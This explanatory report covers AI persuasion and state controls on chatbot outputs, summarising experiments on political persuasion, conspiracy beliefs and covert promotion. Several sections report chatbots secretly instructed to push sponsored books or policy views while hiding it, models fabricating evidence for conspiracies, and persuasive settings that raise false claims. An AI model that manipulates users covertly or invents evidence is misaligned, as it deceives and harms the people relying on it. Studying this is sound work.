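# Mass belief shaping by AI systems and state-mandated controls on AI outputs

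## What it means to shape beliefs and to control AI outputs

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, programs that produce text in reply to whatever a person types. Many people now ask the same few systems their questions, so the answers can affect what a large public believes. For example, a woman tells a chatbot that her city's planned tram line is a waste of money. The chatbot gives passenger figures from other cities and answers her objections, and after ten minutes she supports the line. Governments have also begun to set rules on what chatbots' answers may contain. In one such case, a company in another country may not release its finished chatbot until officials have asked it their own questions and approved the answers.

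The conversation about the tram affects what the listener thinks, while the official test limits what the chatbot may say. The test can do that without changing anyone's opinion, since users may have no interest in the forbidden topics or may read about them elsewhere. Mass belief shaping here means influence by AI systems, intended or not, on what large numbers of people believe. Output control means a state requirement that fixes, restricts or screens what an AI system may say. The rule that keeps the finished chatbot off the market is a form of output control called prior approval, which requires a system to pass an official check before the public may use it.

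An AI system can shape beliefs without anyone intending it to. For example, a chatbot can favour the tram merely because the text it learned from does. Output control requires a state to be involved. If a ministry orders a company to stop its chatbot from discussing elections, that is output control, whereas a company that decides this on its own has made an editorial choice, even though the chatbot refuses to answer the user in both cases.

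### Working definitions

The tram example also illustrates the difference between persuasion and manipulation, which public argument tends to blur. Persuasion changes a belief by offering reasons, evidence or arguments that the person can weigh, as the chatbot did with its passenger figures. Manipulation changes a belief or choice by means that bypass or exploit a person's judgment, often without their knowledge. The chatbot would have manipulated the woman into the same opinion if it had stored, from earlier conversations, that she dreads being alone in old age, and kept bringing up housebound pensioners because that topic wore down her resistance.

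Coercion is making someone comply by threatening to leave them worse off if they refuse. An employer who tells the woman to sign the pro-tram petition or lose her shifts will probably get her signature, but her view of the tram may not change. Coercive thought control is the use of force, threats or closed conditions to make people hold or give up a belief.

Censorship is the suppression of speech by an authority with the power to block or punish it. For example, a city might forbid newspapers and chatbots to mention that its tram project is over budget. Propaganda is organised communication that selects and presents material to win people over to one side. A government, a company or a protest movement can produce it, and every statement in it may be true.

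These categories overlap. Propaganda can persuade or manipulate. Censorship usually coerces the publisher, not the reader. Output control includes more than censorship. For example, a law requiring chatbots to give suicidal users a crisis line's number controls what chatbots say, but few people would call it censorship. Philosophers dispute nearly all of these boundaries, especially the one between persuasion and manipulation.

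### Five places where an answer can be tilted

Tilting an answer means making it more likely to favor one side of a question. Companies that build large general-purpose models can do this at several layers. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, lists them: the selection and filtering of training data, choices during pre-training, post-training, system-level instructions, and automatic guardrails that run while the model is in use. For a chatbot that searches the web, the sources it searches are another layer.

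Training text is the first influence on a model's outputs. In pre-training, a model learns which text is likely by predicting text from a very large collection. If nine in ten of the documents about a protest in a given language come from state media, the most likely continuation of a sentence about the protest in that language will resemble state media. The developer (the company that builds the model) can filter the collection or add to it, but cannot easily undo its effects later without further training.

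Post-training turns this text predictor into a model that answers questions. Typically the developer collects example answers, has human raters or another model choose between pairs of answers, and adjusts the model to make the preferred kind more likely. Someone has to write guidelines for which answers to prefer, and a guideline that asks for balance on contested issues, or for caution about named politicians, affects millions of answers to questions the raters never saw. Developers also train much of a model's refusal behavior at this stage.

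The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model and the user usually does not see. Software places it ahead of the user's message in every conversation. An operator could add one line, "present the tram favourably", and change every conversation within minutes without retraining the model. Of the five places where a model's answers can be slanted, the system prompt takes the least effort to change, and a slant there is the easiest to reverse before anyone notices.

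When a chatbot searches the web, software turns the question into a query, fetches pages and puts passages from them into the model's input. The model then writes its answer largely from those passages, so a ranking formula or a list of blocked sites can tilt the answer without any change to the model. An outside publisher can also tilt it by filling the web with pages made for chatbots to find. The company that runs the service also decides when to show a generated answer. Google switches off AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, for some queries about breaking news and shows original reporting instead, according to *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford.

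Filters are programs separate from the main model, ranging from simple word lists to small models trained to recognise a topic. They check the user's message and the model's answer, and return a refusal instead if either contains a blocked word or topic. The main model may still be able to produce the blocked answer.

| Place | Who sets it directly | Who else can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Developer | Publishers who write the text; states that decide what circulates |
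| Post-training | Developer, or a deploying company that trains the model further | States, through rules on acceptable answers |
| System prompt | Deploying company | States, by order or informal pressure |
| Search sources | Deploying company or its search supplier | Publishers; states that block or fund sites |
| Filters | Developer or deploying company | States that prescribe forbidden topics |

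The company that develops a model sometimes also deploys it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, but often a different company deploys it. The Oversight Board gives the example of a bank that builds a customer service tool on another company's model. The bank can add its own instructions and filters, but it may struggle to override a restriction that the developer built in, so one developer's decision can carry over into every product built on the model.

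Every row of the table involves the state. The Global Network Initiative, a forum of companies and civil society groups, says in its *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* that governments increasingly intervene in the infrastructure, development and deployment of AI systems. Some of these interventions are ordinary regulation or investment, but others give officials direct power over the service. In China, for example, generative AI services register with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's top internet regulator, according to China Daily's *China's records growth in internet users and AI technology* (2025).

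It is very hard to tell from outside which of the five places produced a given tilt. The Oversight Board gave ten commercial models the same requests for political criticism and found that they refused more often when the target was a government that restricts speech. It could not determine whether the cause was the training data, the methods developers use to align models, deliberate restrictions or some mixture. A model's explanation of its own refusal is also generated text, and is poor evidence of the cause. When asked, some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote the same criticism of a different leader.

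### How researchers measure a change of opinion

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can persuade people to support the tram. They could compare people who have discussed it with a chatbot to people who haven't, but those who choose to have such a conversation are already unusual. They could question the same people before and after the conversation, but news in between may also change people's views, and some participants shift their answers towards what they think the researcher wants.

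The usual remedy is a randomised experiment. The researchers recruit, say, 1,000 adults and randomly assign 500 to talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for the tram (the treatment group) and 500 to talk to the same chatbot about cooking (the control group). Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be similar in age, politics and everything else, apart from chance differences. If their views on the tram differ afterwards by more than chance would explain, the conversation about the tram caused the difference.

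Everyone then rates the tram from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly support). In this invented example, the control group averages 50 and the treatment group 56, so the effect is 6 points. Whether that is large depends on how much people's views already differed. The standard deviation measures this spread and is roughly the distance between a typical rating and the average. If it is 30, the effect is 6 ÷ 30 = 0.2 standard deviations. This can be roughly compared with results from studies that used other questions or a seven-point scale.

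Another measure is the number of supporters, meaning people who gave a rating above 50. The control group has 250 supporters out of 500 people, or 50%, and the treatment group has 290, or 58%. Support is therefore 8 percentage points higher in the treatment group, and the number of supporters is 16% higher. The same experiment can correctly be reported as an effect of 6, 0.2, 8 or 16, and headline writers are likely to choose the 16. Confusingly, researchers often also use "percentage points" for a shift on the 0-to-100 rating scale, which here is the 6.

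The effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain. With 500 people per group and a standard deviation of 30, the standard error of the difference is √(30²/500 + 30²/500), or about 1.9 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2.3 to 9.7 points. With 50 people per group, the standard error would be 6 points, too large to distinguish the result from noise.

Even a reliable average shift of six points could mean that everybody moved by six, or that one person in ten moved by sixty. Researchers also usually collect the rating minutes after the conversation, which is why better studies question people again some weeks later. And the participants talked to the chatbot because the researchers asked them to. If only one adult in ten would ever have that conversation unprompted, a 6-point shift among them would move the population average by 0.6 points, so the size of the audience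 matters about as much as the strength of the argument.

### How many people use chatbots, and for what

Chatbots in general have a very large audience. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. That figure may overstate the number of people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points out that an earlier study by OpenAI researchers counted logged-in users by account and other visitors by browser cookie, so someone with two accounts or two devices could be counted twice.

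China had more than 700 million users of generative AI at the end of June 2026, over half its population, and 76% of them used it to answer questions, according to official internet statistics reported in Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). The analytics firm QuestMobile counted fewer, 499 million monthly users in May, but it included only stand-alone AI apps, not assistants built into phones and other software (TechNode, 2026). Doubao had 382 million of those users, so a single change to its system prompt could reach more people than live in the United States. Qwen had 167 million and DeepSeek 130 million.

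Far fewer people use chatbots for news than use them overall. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February survey for the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, which found that about half of US adults use chatbots and a quarter use them daily. Only 13% said they used them to get news. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that by August, 15% were getting news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, while 65% never did. Only 1% preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news. The Reuters Institute, which surveys dozens of countries, puts weekly use for news at 10%, up from 7% in 2025, with 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest.

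An even smaller share of people use chatbots for politics, at least when the question is specific. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that in mid-October 2026, three weeks before the US midterms, 8% of adults said they were using chatbots for information about the elections. *Views on AI in elections* (Verasight, 2026), an April poll of 1,000 US adults, asked a broader question and found much higher use: 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves up to 44% who sometimes do. That is hard to reconcile with Pew's finding that half the country uses no chatbot, unless nearly every user has asked about politics at some point, so the 8% figure is the safer guide to election use.

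The news site Fingerlakes1.com, in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), reports that 76% of these users looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had met elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. Only 427 respondents fell into this group, so each figure could be off by nearly six points. Still, 40% of 8% is about 3% of U.S. adults, or several million people. Some of them will have been given the name of a candidate to vote for. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, for the US broadcaster NPR, reports that chatbots recommended candidates and got voting facts wrong.

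Using chatbots to check claims deserves as much attention as using them for voting advice. The Reuters Institute found that a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a source is reliable. A biased answer affects more than one belief, since it changes which newspapers or officials the person will believe next time.

These figures all describe people who chose to use a chatbot. But search engines now show AI-written summaries to people who did not ask for them, and 77% of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). In the February survey by Gottfried and colleagues, six in ten said they read them, and another tenth were not sure whether they had.

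## How a conversation with an AI changes a person's mind

The 6-point shift in the invented tram experiment is on the low side of what researchers have measured in real experiments. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set so far, with 76,977 responses from UK adults who discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Each participant rated some political statements from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statements again. The average persuasive conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

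Part of the effect comes from the conversation itself. People who only read a 200-word message by GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, shifted their views by 6.1 points, while people who talked with the same model shifted theirs by about 9. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear benefit from interaction, or from tailoring a message to its reader. That study asked Americans about different issues, but the disagreement is more likely due to its smaller sample, in which a 3-point difference is easy to miss.

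### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model's size, the information it had about the participant, its instructions and its post-training. The gains below are in points on the 0-to-100 scale, and the right-hand column shows how far opinions shifted without each change.

| Change | Gain | Shift without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing in pre-training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
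| Information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Reward modelling, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Reward modelling, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| OpenAI's own update of GPT-4o | 3.5 | 8.6 |

In the paper, post-training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting made them up to 27% more persuasive. The 27% gain came from instructing models to use facts. The 51% gain is a best case. On average, reward modelling made the open models about a third more persuasive and the commercial ones about 6%.

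For reward modelling, the researchers used 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone to train a second model. This model predicted how far each possible reply would move the person's opinion, given the conversation up to that point. In new conversations, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. The commercial models may have gained less because their candidates were too similar for selection to help much. The researchers also trained open models to imitate 9,000 of the most successful conversations, but this had no measurable effect on persuasion.

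Reward modelling made Llama 3.1-8B, a free model small enough to run on a good laptop, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign or a foreign intelligence service could build such a system without asking any AI company for access or facing its safeguards.

Making a model larger is an inefficient way to make it more persuasive. On the researchers' fitted curve, a hundredfold increase in computing would add only 3.2 points. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. Outsiders cannot see what OpenAI changed between the versions, so they cannot tell whether the gain was intended or a side effect.

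Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal information, from pasting the participant's own explanation of their view into the prompt to training on nine further facts such as age and party. None increased persuasion by more than a point. This may surprise anyone who remembers Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that claimed to sway voters in 2016 with messages fitted to their personalities. However, a chatbot could store much more than nine facts and a short explanation over a year of daily use. The researchers also did not test the manipulation in the tram example, where the chatbot exploits a fear that the woman confided months earlier.

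### Why facts persuade, and what they cost in accuracy

The researchers gave the models eight sets of instructions. One was simply "Be as persuasive as you can". Others prescribed techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as storytelling, moral reframing (putting the case in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the person's experiences before arguing). The models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence. They were less persuasive with moral reframing or deep canvassing than with the plain instruction.

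The more persuasive settings all had high information density, meaning many checkable factual claims per conversation. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 under other instructions. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between settings, and for 75% among the commercial models. These correlations don't establish that density causes persuasion, because an instruction to use facts may also change a chatbot's tone or the length of its replies.

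There are several possible reasons why piling up claims works. Each claim may add a little weight. A longer list may also be more likely to include the one argument that this listener cares about. Someone who opposes the tram because of its cost will ignore the emissions figures, but a chatbot that brings up 25 facts will probably mention cost. Or people may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without examining the claims. The first two would count as persuasion under the definition used here. The third is closer to manipulation because it bypasses the person's judgment, and the data don't show how much of the effect it accounts for.

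The models' claims were often wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, after confirming on a sample that its ratings largely agreed with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the most persuasive settings tended to be less accurate. Telling the models to use facts lowered the accurate share from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for the larger GPT-4.5 (from 82% to 72% in a later round). Reward modelling lowered the open models' accuracy by 2 percentage points. The GPT-4o update that raised persuasion by 3.5 points lowered accuracy by almost 13 points.

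A chatbot that used the most persuasive setting of every lever at once would move the average person by an estimated 15.9 points and someone who initially disagreed by 26.1. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average setting.

The evidence suggests that lies do not persuade better than facts. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Training on successful conversations raised accuracy by 5 percentage points and left persuasion unchanged. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, David Rand, a senior author, said that a model pushed to produce claims runs out of accurate ones and starts inventing others. On this account, false claims are a by-product of making many claims, but an operator who cares only about winning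 still has no reason to remove them.

### AI against expert humans

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), gives better evidence on the role of volume. It matched participants live with either a commercial AI model or a human persuader, without telling them which. Each pair chatted by text about one of ten British policy questions, for a median of 14 minutes. The four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted participants' views on average, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further the AI shifted them.

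| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the questions themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament group was roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants. No individual beat the AI's average by more than chance would explain. Of the participants who began on the other side, the AI persuaded 48% to support its position, while the human groups persuaded between 24% and 34%.

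The researchers invited 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could question it, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by one point, too little to distinguish from chance.

The debaters had written 54-word replies and taken about 95 seconds over each, whereas the AI had produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take 1.7, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in how far they moved people.

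The limit changed the speed, length and content of the AI's replies together, so it cannot prove that the claims alone were responsible. But participants' ratings suggest that the claims mattered most. They rated the slower AI about 12 points lower out of 100 on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned from it, but only 6 or 7 points lower on how enjoyable or understanding it was. The AI's advantage probably came from having more material ready and delivering it instantly, rather than from arguing better sentence for sentence. The rules made this advantage larger than it would be in some real settings, because the humans could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for an answer. A campaign worker with a file of ready-made replies might come closer to matching the AI.

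### Votes, signatures and purchases

Opinions on policy are easier to move than opinions on famous politicians. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) tested whether chatbots could change opinions on politicians. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the study recruited 2,306 US citizens before the 2024 presidential election and had each chat with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Three rounds of messages raised support for the favoured candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports a stronger effect on people who opposed the candidate, with likely Trump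 voters moving 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes.

Opposition voters in Canada and Poland shifted more, by up to 10 points (The Star's *Studies* (2025)). The largest shift was among about 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, according to Scientific American. By late 2024 most Americans had heard a lot about Trump but probably little about psychedelics policy, so a new fact about psychedelics could make more difference.

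As in the British experiments, evidence worked better than other techniques. Chatbots that gave no evidence were less persuasive, and conversations about policy moved people more than conversations about personality. The models were instructed to stick to the facts, and most of their claims were accurate, but in all three countries those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims. Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasion may exploit imbalances in the models' knowledge. If so, chatbots arguing for one side could mislead people more than those arguing for the other, even if their operator gave both the same instructions.

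These shifts are not directly comparable with the effect of political advertising, although coverage of the *Nature* study often compares them favourably. Vargiu and Nai cite a realistic estimate that advertising moves less than one percentage point of votes. That estimate concerns actual votes and advertisements that people can ignore, while the study measured points on a preference scale among participants who were paying attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes a fairer test, in which people either watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds or talked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model by the AI company Anthropic. The two were almost equally persuasive. Conversation therefore seems to have a solid advantage over a written message, but not over a good advertisement.

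Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as a signatory, a participant had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The increase in the second experiment was large considering that support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations.

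The settings that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Instructing the chatbot to give facts about the issue was among the best settings for changing opinions but the worst of eight for signing, with an effect of 16.2 points. A mixture of techniques, including asking for small commitments first and helping people plan when and how to act, reached 23.7 points. The correlation between the two effects was close to zero, but with only 15 settings in one experiment and 8 in the other, the analysis could have missed a moderate one. The two effects seem to have come from different people, since opinions changed mostly among those who did not yet support the cause, while signing rose mostly among those who already did. A chatbot can therefore help a campaign mobilize its existing supporters even if it changes few minds.

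The contest with human experts ended with a similar test involving money. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and had either an AI model or a professional fundraiser ask for some of it for Save the Children. The 18 fundraisers came from a firm that had collected more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21. Here the AI did use facts, specifically about what each donation would achieve. The fundraisers had to work by text chat, so an experienced canvasser's voice and manner could not help them.

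Most of these participants knew that someone was trying to influence them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested what happens when people don't know. In the study, 2,012 regular readers chose an e-book from a real catalogue in which the researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. When an ordinary search page listed sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, about the share expected from random choice. With a chatbot instructed to promote those titles, 61.2% did. Adding a "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand lowered this only to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance.

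When the chatbot was also instructed to hide what it was doing, 40.7% of participants still picked a sponsored title, and only about 15% reported noticing any bias. This is manipulation by the definition used here, because the readers believed they were getting impartial advice. Few people care much which of two novels they read, so the same method would presumably move political views far less. But the experiment shows that people are poor at noticing when a chatbot has been instructed to serve someone else's interests.

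### How long the effects last

Most of the change in political opinion fades, but some lasts for months. One month after talking with GPT-4o, participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments in *Science* retained 36% to 42% of the original shift. Vargiu and Nai report that voters in the *Nature* study retained about a third after the same interval.

The contest with experts had the longest follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again, mostly about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants who had talked about Save the Children received another £1 after four and a half months, and the conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

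A campaign that wanted to use these effects would therefore have to reach people shortly before they vote. But a trace of the effect remained after ten months, which is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers or careless answering. At least part of the original shift was probably a real change of mind.

Changes in belief about conspiracy theories have lasted longer than changes in views on policy. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers discuss their theories with GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model. The model responded to the specific evidence each person gave. Belief fell by about 20%, and the drop lasted at least two months. One plausible reason for the difference is that someone who learns why a piece of evidence is mistaken has little reason to start believing it again, whereas people keep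 encountering news and arguments that could change their views on policy.

### Whether truth has an advantage

Many readers took the conspiracy result as good news about the power of evidence in general. Psychologists had long thought conspiracy beliefs were almost immune to correction because they satisfy emotional needs. Later work has mostly supported the result. *Just the facts* describes eight versions of the dialogue, tested with 1,297 people, and most versions worked. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the method works even when people think the AI is human. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, belief fell by 7 points among people who discussed their theory with a chatbot and rose slightly in the control group. About 12% of the chatbot group went from believing to doubting, compared with fewer than 1% of the control group.

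But in all of these experiments, the chatbot argued for the truth. If people change their minds because the evidence is good, a chatbot arguing for something false should do much worse. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued either for or against it. Fact-checks classed 91% of the theories as false.

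The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed the safeguards. It lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 points when it argued in favour, a difference in size that could easily be due to chance. The ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, had similar effects (12.9 down, 11.9 up) and agreed to promote the theory 97% of the time. Nearly a quarter of its claims for the conspiracy were false. Even so, participants rated the chatbot that promoted the conspiracy as more informative, and its arguments as stronger, than the one that debunked it.

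People do not seem to notice false claims during the conversation. In the contest with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt lied to (a correlation of 0.05), and people felt they had learned as much from wrong claims as from right ones. This is understandable, since a person who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes has no time to look them up.

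Requiring an AI model to argue accurately gives true claims an advantage over false ones. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told a model to use only accurate arguments, its effect when arguing against conspiracy theories stayed almost as large, at 11.0 points, while its effect when arguing for them fell by about two thirds, to 4.6 points. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to argue for a conspiracy theory, the model did not really do so, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. The remaining effect came partly from paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, so a fact-checker who checked each claim separately would not catch it. For example, a chatbot could report that a government once ran a secret programme but leave out that the programme had nothing to do with the theory under discussion.

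A developer can also build this restraint into a model. In the last of the four experiments, the prompt told the models to argue for conspiracies and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 complied, and raised belief in the conspiracies by 16 to 23 points. Claude's claims were false 41% of the time, Grok's 82% and Gemini's 89%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the conspiracy despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. All four were leading commercial models at the time, so the difference must lie in how their developers trained them.

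Even without such restraint, truth had some advantages. Very large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against a conspiracy theory. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when it argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting level. After hearing the case against their theory, many fewer people said they would share a post supporting it, and many more said they would share one opposing it. The case in favour changed people's beliefs but had much less effect on what they said they would share.

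*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) adds some evidence that true claims persuade better than false ones when people can discuss them. Hints alone, without discussion, moved people from true claims to false ones as easily as the reverse. The advantage of true claims in discussion was smaller for language models than for human persuaders, and it may shrink further as models become more persuasive.

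These experiments suggest that true claims have little advantage over false ones during the conversation itself. Their advantage comes mostly from what the model will write, which the operator and the developer control, and from what happens afterwards, when someone corrects the record or the person has to defend the belief in front of others. Those later checks depend on other people being free to respond.

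Distrusting a chatbot gives people some protection against being misled, but it also makes them harder to persuade of true claims. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question on which they disagreed with most economists with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view. ChatGPT was less persuasive with people who had first read that its training data favoured the opposing party. Politicians may therefore be able to get voters to disregard an accurate chatbot simply by calling it biased.

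### What paid conversations cannot show

Almost everyone in these experiments took part for money. Participants stayed longer than they had to, which suggests they found the conversations interesting, but this doesn't show how many people would start one unprompted. The voters who knew least about politics were the easiest to persuade, according to Scientific American, but these voters are probably also among the least likely to spend 15 minutes discussing policy with an AI.

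The chatbots also had instructions to persuade. A model answering an ordinary user's question about a tax proposal usually has no such instructions, and a mild or accidental slant may have a much smaller effect than any reported here. That effect may also last longer if the same slant appears in every answer for years, but a single-session experiment cannot test this.

The participants also heard from no one else during the session. In a real election, the other party has chatbots and advertisements too, and voters have friends who disagree with them. If two equally persuasive systems argue for opposite sides, their effects might largely cancel out, or people might stop listening to both. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that their persuaders and participants were strangers, and that people may respond differently to someone they know and trust. Many people now talk to the same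 chatbot every day, which could make it more like a friend than a canvasser. Only a longer experiment in ordinary life can show whether repeated conversations build on one another. In one of the first such experiments, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), they hardly did.

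## How much AI persuasion achieves in everyday use

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested what a company could achieve through stealth persuasion, which here meant secretly telling its chatbot to promote a policy during users' ordinary conversations. The policy was universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone.

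The researchers built a chatbot service with web search and voice, like commercial ones, that ran on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the service. In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided the 3,160 who were still active into three groups.

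For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people had a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of basic income. The researchers picked a side at random for the few who had no view. Another 1,106 people had the same chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 also had the ordinary chatbot, but their final survey included one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, much like those in the experiments described earlier.

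Under the hidden instruction, the chatbot was to bring up basic income only if the conversation already touched on jobs, money, taxes or automation. It was to mention the subject in passing, at most once per conversation, and add a sentence or two for or against it. A chatbot promoting the tram in this way would help a user with her household budget and then remark that the new line could save her some petrol. A second model checked the mentions, and the software deleted a closing paragraph if the mention in it looked forced.

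Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected it to be an easy topic for AI persuasion. Few Americans have a firm opinion on it, politicians of both parties have backed similar ideas, and it is relevant to many everyday questions about work and money. AI companies also have a plausible interest in the subject. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, chairs a non-profit that has studied basic income as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

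### Eight weeks against one conversation

The stealth instruction moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The table compares each with the groups that received no persuasion. For the vote, the researchers counted support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a yes and everything else as a no.

| | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
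|---|---|---|
| Shift in views (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical number of words in sentences naming basic income | 54 | 212 |
| Rise in feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Rise in feeling that it was biased (standard deviations) | 0.12 | 1.28 |

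The estimated stealth effect, 0.034, is barely statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from zero to 0.069, so the true effect could be twice as large or practically nothing. Other researchers have found that campaign advertisements change how much voters like a candidate by about 0.034.

The effect also showed no sign of growing over time. Participants answered one question about basic income every week, and the researchers detected no difference between the stealth group and the others in any of the seven weekly surveys. This is evidence against the idea that a faint slant, repeated for weeks, adds up to a large change of opinion, though eight weeks is short compared with the years someone might use a chatbot.

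### Few openings and weak mentions

The average effect was small because the message reached few people and had little effect on those it reached.

The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. After five weeks, two thirds of the group had not seen a single mention. To give the chatbot more chances to bring it up, the researchers then added an economics story to the daily news page and a list of suggested topics to the home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen at least one mention. Without these additions, reaching the same number of people would have taken another 11 weeks.

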